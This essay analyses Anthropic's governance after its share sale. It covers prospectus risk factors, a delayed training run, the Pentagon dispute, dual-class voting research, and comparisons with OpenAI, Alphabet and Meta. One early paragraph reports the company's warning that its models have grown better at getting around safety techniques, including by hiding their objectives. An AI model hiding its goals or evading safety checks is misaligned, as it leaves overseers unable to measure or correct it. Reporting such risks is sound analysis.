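| It had already delayed a training run by more than a month to protect its model weights | Nobody said that training could slip |
| The rules it campaigns for could "slow our growth relative to competitors" | Managers are lobbying against their own shareholders |
| Its public positions on AI could bring political backlash | Managers should have kept quiet in Washington |
| Insurers may not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident | Money spent on prevention is wasted |
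| Class A holders generally cannot affect the outcome of any vote | Managers ignore ordinary shareholders |

The insurance warning is the most useful for defending a delay. If no insurer can pay for a catastrophe, the company and its shareholders bear the loss, up to everything they have invested. Prevention is then their only protection, so even a selfish investor has reason to want it.

Anthropic also wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It warned that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, which may make their alignment harder to measure. Investors who took these warnings seriously would have little reason to be surprised if the company spent more time on alignment work.

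Warnings give companies only limited legal protection. A 1995 law shields companies' forecasts if they come with meaningful cautions, but Congress excluded forecasts that a company makes in its initial share sale. Judges also object when a company warns that something "could" happen after it already has. In 2021 a federal appeals court let investors sue Alphabet for telling them that its risks were unchanged after its staff had discovered a security flaw in the Google+ social network. Anthropic avoided this problem by disclosing that it had already delayed training.

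Precise warnings seem to inform investors better than vague ones. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), Hope, Hu and Lu found that investors reacted more strongly to annual reports whose risk factors named specifics such as people, places and amounts, and that analysts assessed those companies' risks better. By this standard, the phrase "more than a month" is more useful to investors than a page about responsible development. But readers have to find it, and Nolan counted about 94 pages of risk factors in a filing of roughly 300 pages.

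Lansing is unimpressed by Anthropic's frankness, because a company selling shares has to disclose its risks whether or not it cares about them. That is a fair reason not to treat the risk factors as proof of good intentions. But when Coxon resigned in protest in September, Lansing suggests, Amodei could not easily deny the danger because a draft prospectus already on file confirmed it. Disclosure meant for investors can make it harder for managers to play down a risk later, when they may want to end a delay early.

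### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's refusal to lift two limits on military use is the clearest case of the company keeping a cautious decision despite the consequences. The US government wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon later designated the company a supply-chain risk.

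In August a federal court in California largely sided with Anthropic and ruled that the government had retaliated against it for its speech, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation 2–1. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

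Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in the prospectus of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Customers might delay or decide against buying its products, or demand extra protection in their contracts. The company's value more than doubled in the months after Trump's order, so the losses have been bearable so far. But investors may have cared much more about its sales to businesses than about federal contracts, and nobody knows what the company would be worth without the dispute.

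Anthropic's limits probably survived because it had publicly named the two specific uses they covered. Anyone could have seen it give in, so giving in would have been humiliating and might have led staff to leave. Anthropic's ownership rules explain little about the outcome. The founders did not yet have their Class F share in February, and the pressure came from a customer and its president, which no share structure can prevent.

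Anthropic removed the general duty to pause from its scaling policy in the same month, under the same owners, directors and trust. A company's structure may let its leaders keep cautious decisions, but the leaders still choose which ones to keep.

### Did the prospectus undersell Anthropic's caution?

Mowshowitz read the prospectus as Anthropic's attempt to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible. He thought the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, because it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated most alignment problems as prosaic. He expected Anthropic to bring in outside evaluators on its own but to slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

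Anthropic had taken a similar position before. Quartz (2026) reported in June that the company had stopped short of calling for an immediate unilateral pause, because that would change who leads the field without bringing about the wider deliberation needed. It wanted several leading developers in different countries to stop under the same conditions, with a way to check on one another.

Anthropic can reconcile the delay of 30 November with Amodei's rejection of a general pause, which he still called "infeasible and undesirable" in the same essay. The company postponed one training run and carried on with other work. But the delay does contradict the impression Mowshowitz got from the filing. Either he read too much into the document, the company was more cautious than it had let investors believe, or its plans changed in five weeks.

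A company that tells investors it is willing to lose money for safety may get less for its shares, but it can point to that statement if it later does lose money. If it says that only joint action makes sense and then acts alone, shareholders can fairly say they expected something else. Shareholders had little reason to complain in November, because the shares rose and analysts thought the delay too short to matter. A year-long delay would test how well the prospectus had prepared them.

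The prospectus may also make the next delay harder to defend. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic told investors it will lose to its rivals unless its models help to build better ones. Someone who wanted to end a long delay could quote that passage to the board.

### OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta

Axios underrated OpenAI's nonprofit foundation in June when it judged Anthropic's public benefit status "a bigger deal." OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation too, and the foundation appoints its directors. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it accepted conditions from the attorneys general of Delaware and California. On safety and security, its directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the foundation can halt the release of a model.

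On paper, OpenAI's rules protect a cautious decision better than Anthropic's do. Anthropic's directors have to balance safety against profit, and its trustees have no power to stop a release. But in practice much depends on who holds the positions. At the time of OpenAI's restructuring, almost the same people sat on the boards of the foundation and the company, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. The foundation also owns more than a fifth of the business and loses money when OpenAI's value falls, while Anthropic's trustees have no such stake in their company.

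Alphabet and Meta give their founders extra votes but have no trust, foundation or public benefit status. Mark Zuckerberg has controlled a majority of Meta's votes since it listed in 2012. Before Google's share sale in 2004, Larry Page and Sergey Brin warned investors in a letter that they would sacrifice short-term results for long-term benefits, and that their voting structure would make the company hard for outsiders to influence. Google was an early example of a company using disclosure and voting control together.

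Meta's experience in 2022 shows how much protection voting control gives. That October, the investment firm Altimeter published a letter urging Zuckerberg to cut staff and spend less on data centres and virtual reality. Days later Meta reported poor results, and its shares fell by about a quarter in one day. Nobody could have outvoted Zuckerberg, but in November he dismissed 11,000 employees, and the company soon lowered its spending plans. He continued with virtual reality, and the division responsible for it lost about $14 billion in 2022 and $16 billion in 2023.

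Zuckerberg seems to have protected the project he cared about most and made concessions elsewhere. If other founders do the same, a safety delay will survive a fall in the share price when they believe in it, but may be one of the first things they drop when they do not.

### Do unequal votes lengthen horizons or entrench managers?

Companies with unequal voting rights have become much more common. Lichtenberg reports data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Among the technology companies that went public in 2025, 15 out of 31 did.

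Supporters of unequal voting rights say that founders who can't lose their jobs will invest for the long term. In Ritter's figures, technology companies that listed with unequal votes since 1980 have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with equal votes have trailed by 2.4 points. But investors let founders keep extra votes mostly when they badly want the shares, so the founders of the most promising companies are the most likely to get them, and those companies might have done just as well with equal votes.

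*Growth opportunities, short-term market pressure, and dual-class share structure* (Jordan, Kim and Liu, 2016) looked more directly at the pressure on managers. Companies with unequal voting rights had fewer short-term institutional investors, fewer analysts and a lower risk of takeover. They also grew faster and did more research. This agrees with He and Tian's finding that analyst coverage reduced patenting less at companies whose managers were hard to dismiss.

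Extra voting rights can entrench insiders who own little stock, because they keep control while bearing only a small part of the losses from their mistakes. *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) compared American companies by the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the ownership. Where the gap was wider, chief executives were paid more and were more likely to make acquisitions that destroyed value, and investors valued each dollar of the company's cash less.

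Anthropic has a wide gap between ownership and voting control. Its founders own about 240 million Class A shares each, together roughly 9% of the company, but they have more than half of the general votes. They have also pledged to give away 80% of their stock. Once they do, they will own about 2% and keep the same control, which will widen the gap that worried Masulis and colleagues. However, people who give away most of their fortune may be less likely to use their position to enrich themselves.

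Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, found that companies with unequal votes were worth more than similar companies when they listed, but that this advantage faded over the following years. A founder's vision may be most valuable early on, but the founder can ignore criticism for as long as the unequal votes last. Anthropic's founders can keep their Class F share for decades, provided at least three of them stay.

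None of these studies measured safety. The closest, Bertrand and Mullainathan's *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), compared companies before and after state laws protected their managers from takeovers. Protected managers paid their workers more, closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and productivity fell. They avoided trouble rather than building the empires many economists would have predicted. This was bad for shareholders, but at an AI company the same caution might mean fewer reckless training runs. It could also mean that managers never get round to difficult security work.

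### The same protection for dropping a safeguard

Rules that stop investors from reversing a company's cautious decisions protect its incautious ones too. After thousands of employees objected to a Pentagon contract in 2018, Google promised not to build AI for weapons. In February 2025 it dropped the promise, and shareholders who wanted to keep it could not outvote the founders.

Anthropic's founders have the same freedom. If they and the board decided to start pretraining in December, an investor who had bought shares because of the company's caution could sell them, or sue and probably lose. The trustees could object, but Anthropic has not said it needs their consent to shorten a delay. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports critics' view that a stock market listing will test the company's commitment to safety. The listing may test the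 founders more, since it left them with more formal power than they had before.

A written standard for ending the delay would restrain them more. Axios reported that during Anthropic's summer pause, each team moved to security work had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job. For the November delay, the public has only Amodei's statement that it could last longer "if we are not satisfied" with progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). If Anthropic published criteria like those it used in the summer, the trustees, the staff and the press could check whether it had met them.

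Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes, but no voting structure can make customers or employees stay. A fall in the share price cannot take back the money the company raised in November. It sold about 956 million new shares at $83, for $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026), and NPR reports another $26 billion from a private sale. But if a long delay drove away a tenth of its business, Anthropic would lose about $1.7 billion in revenue every quarter, based on Mowshowitz's figure of $16.8 billion for the third quarter. A fall in the share price would also immediately reduce the value of employees' stock, and a rival could offer them more. If they left, Anthropic would have fewer people to train its next model.
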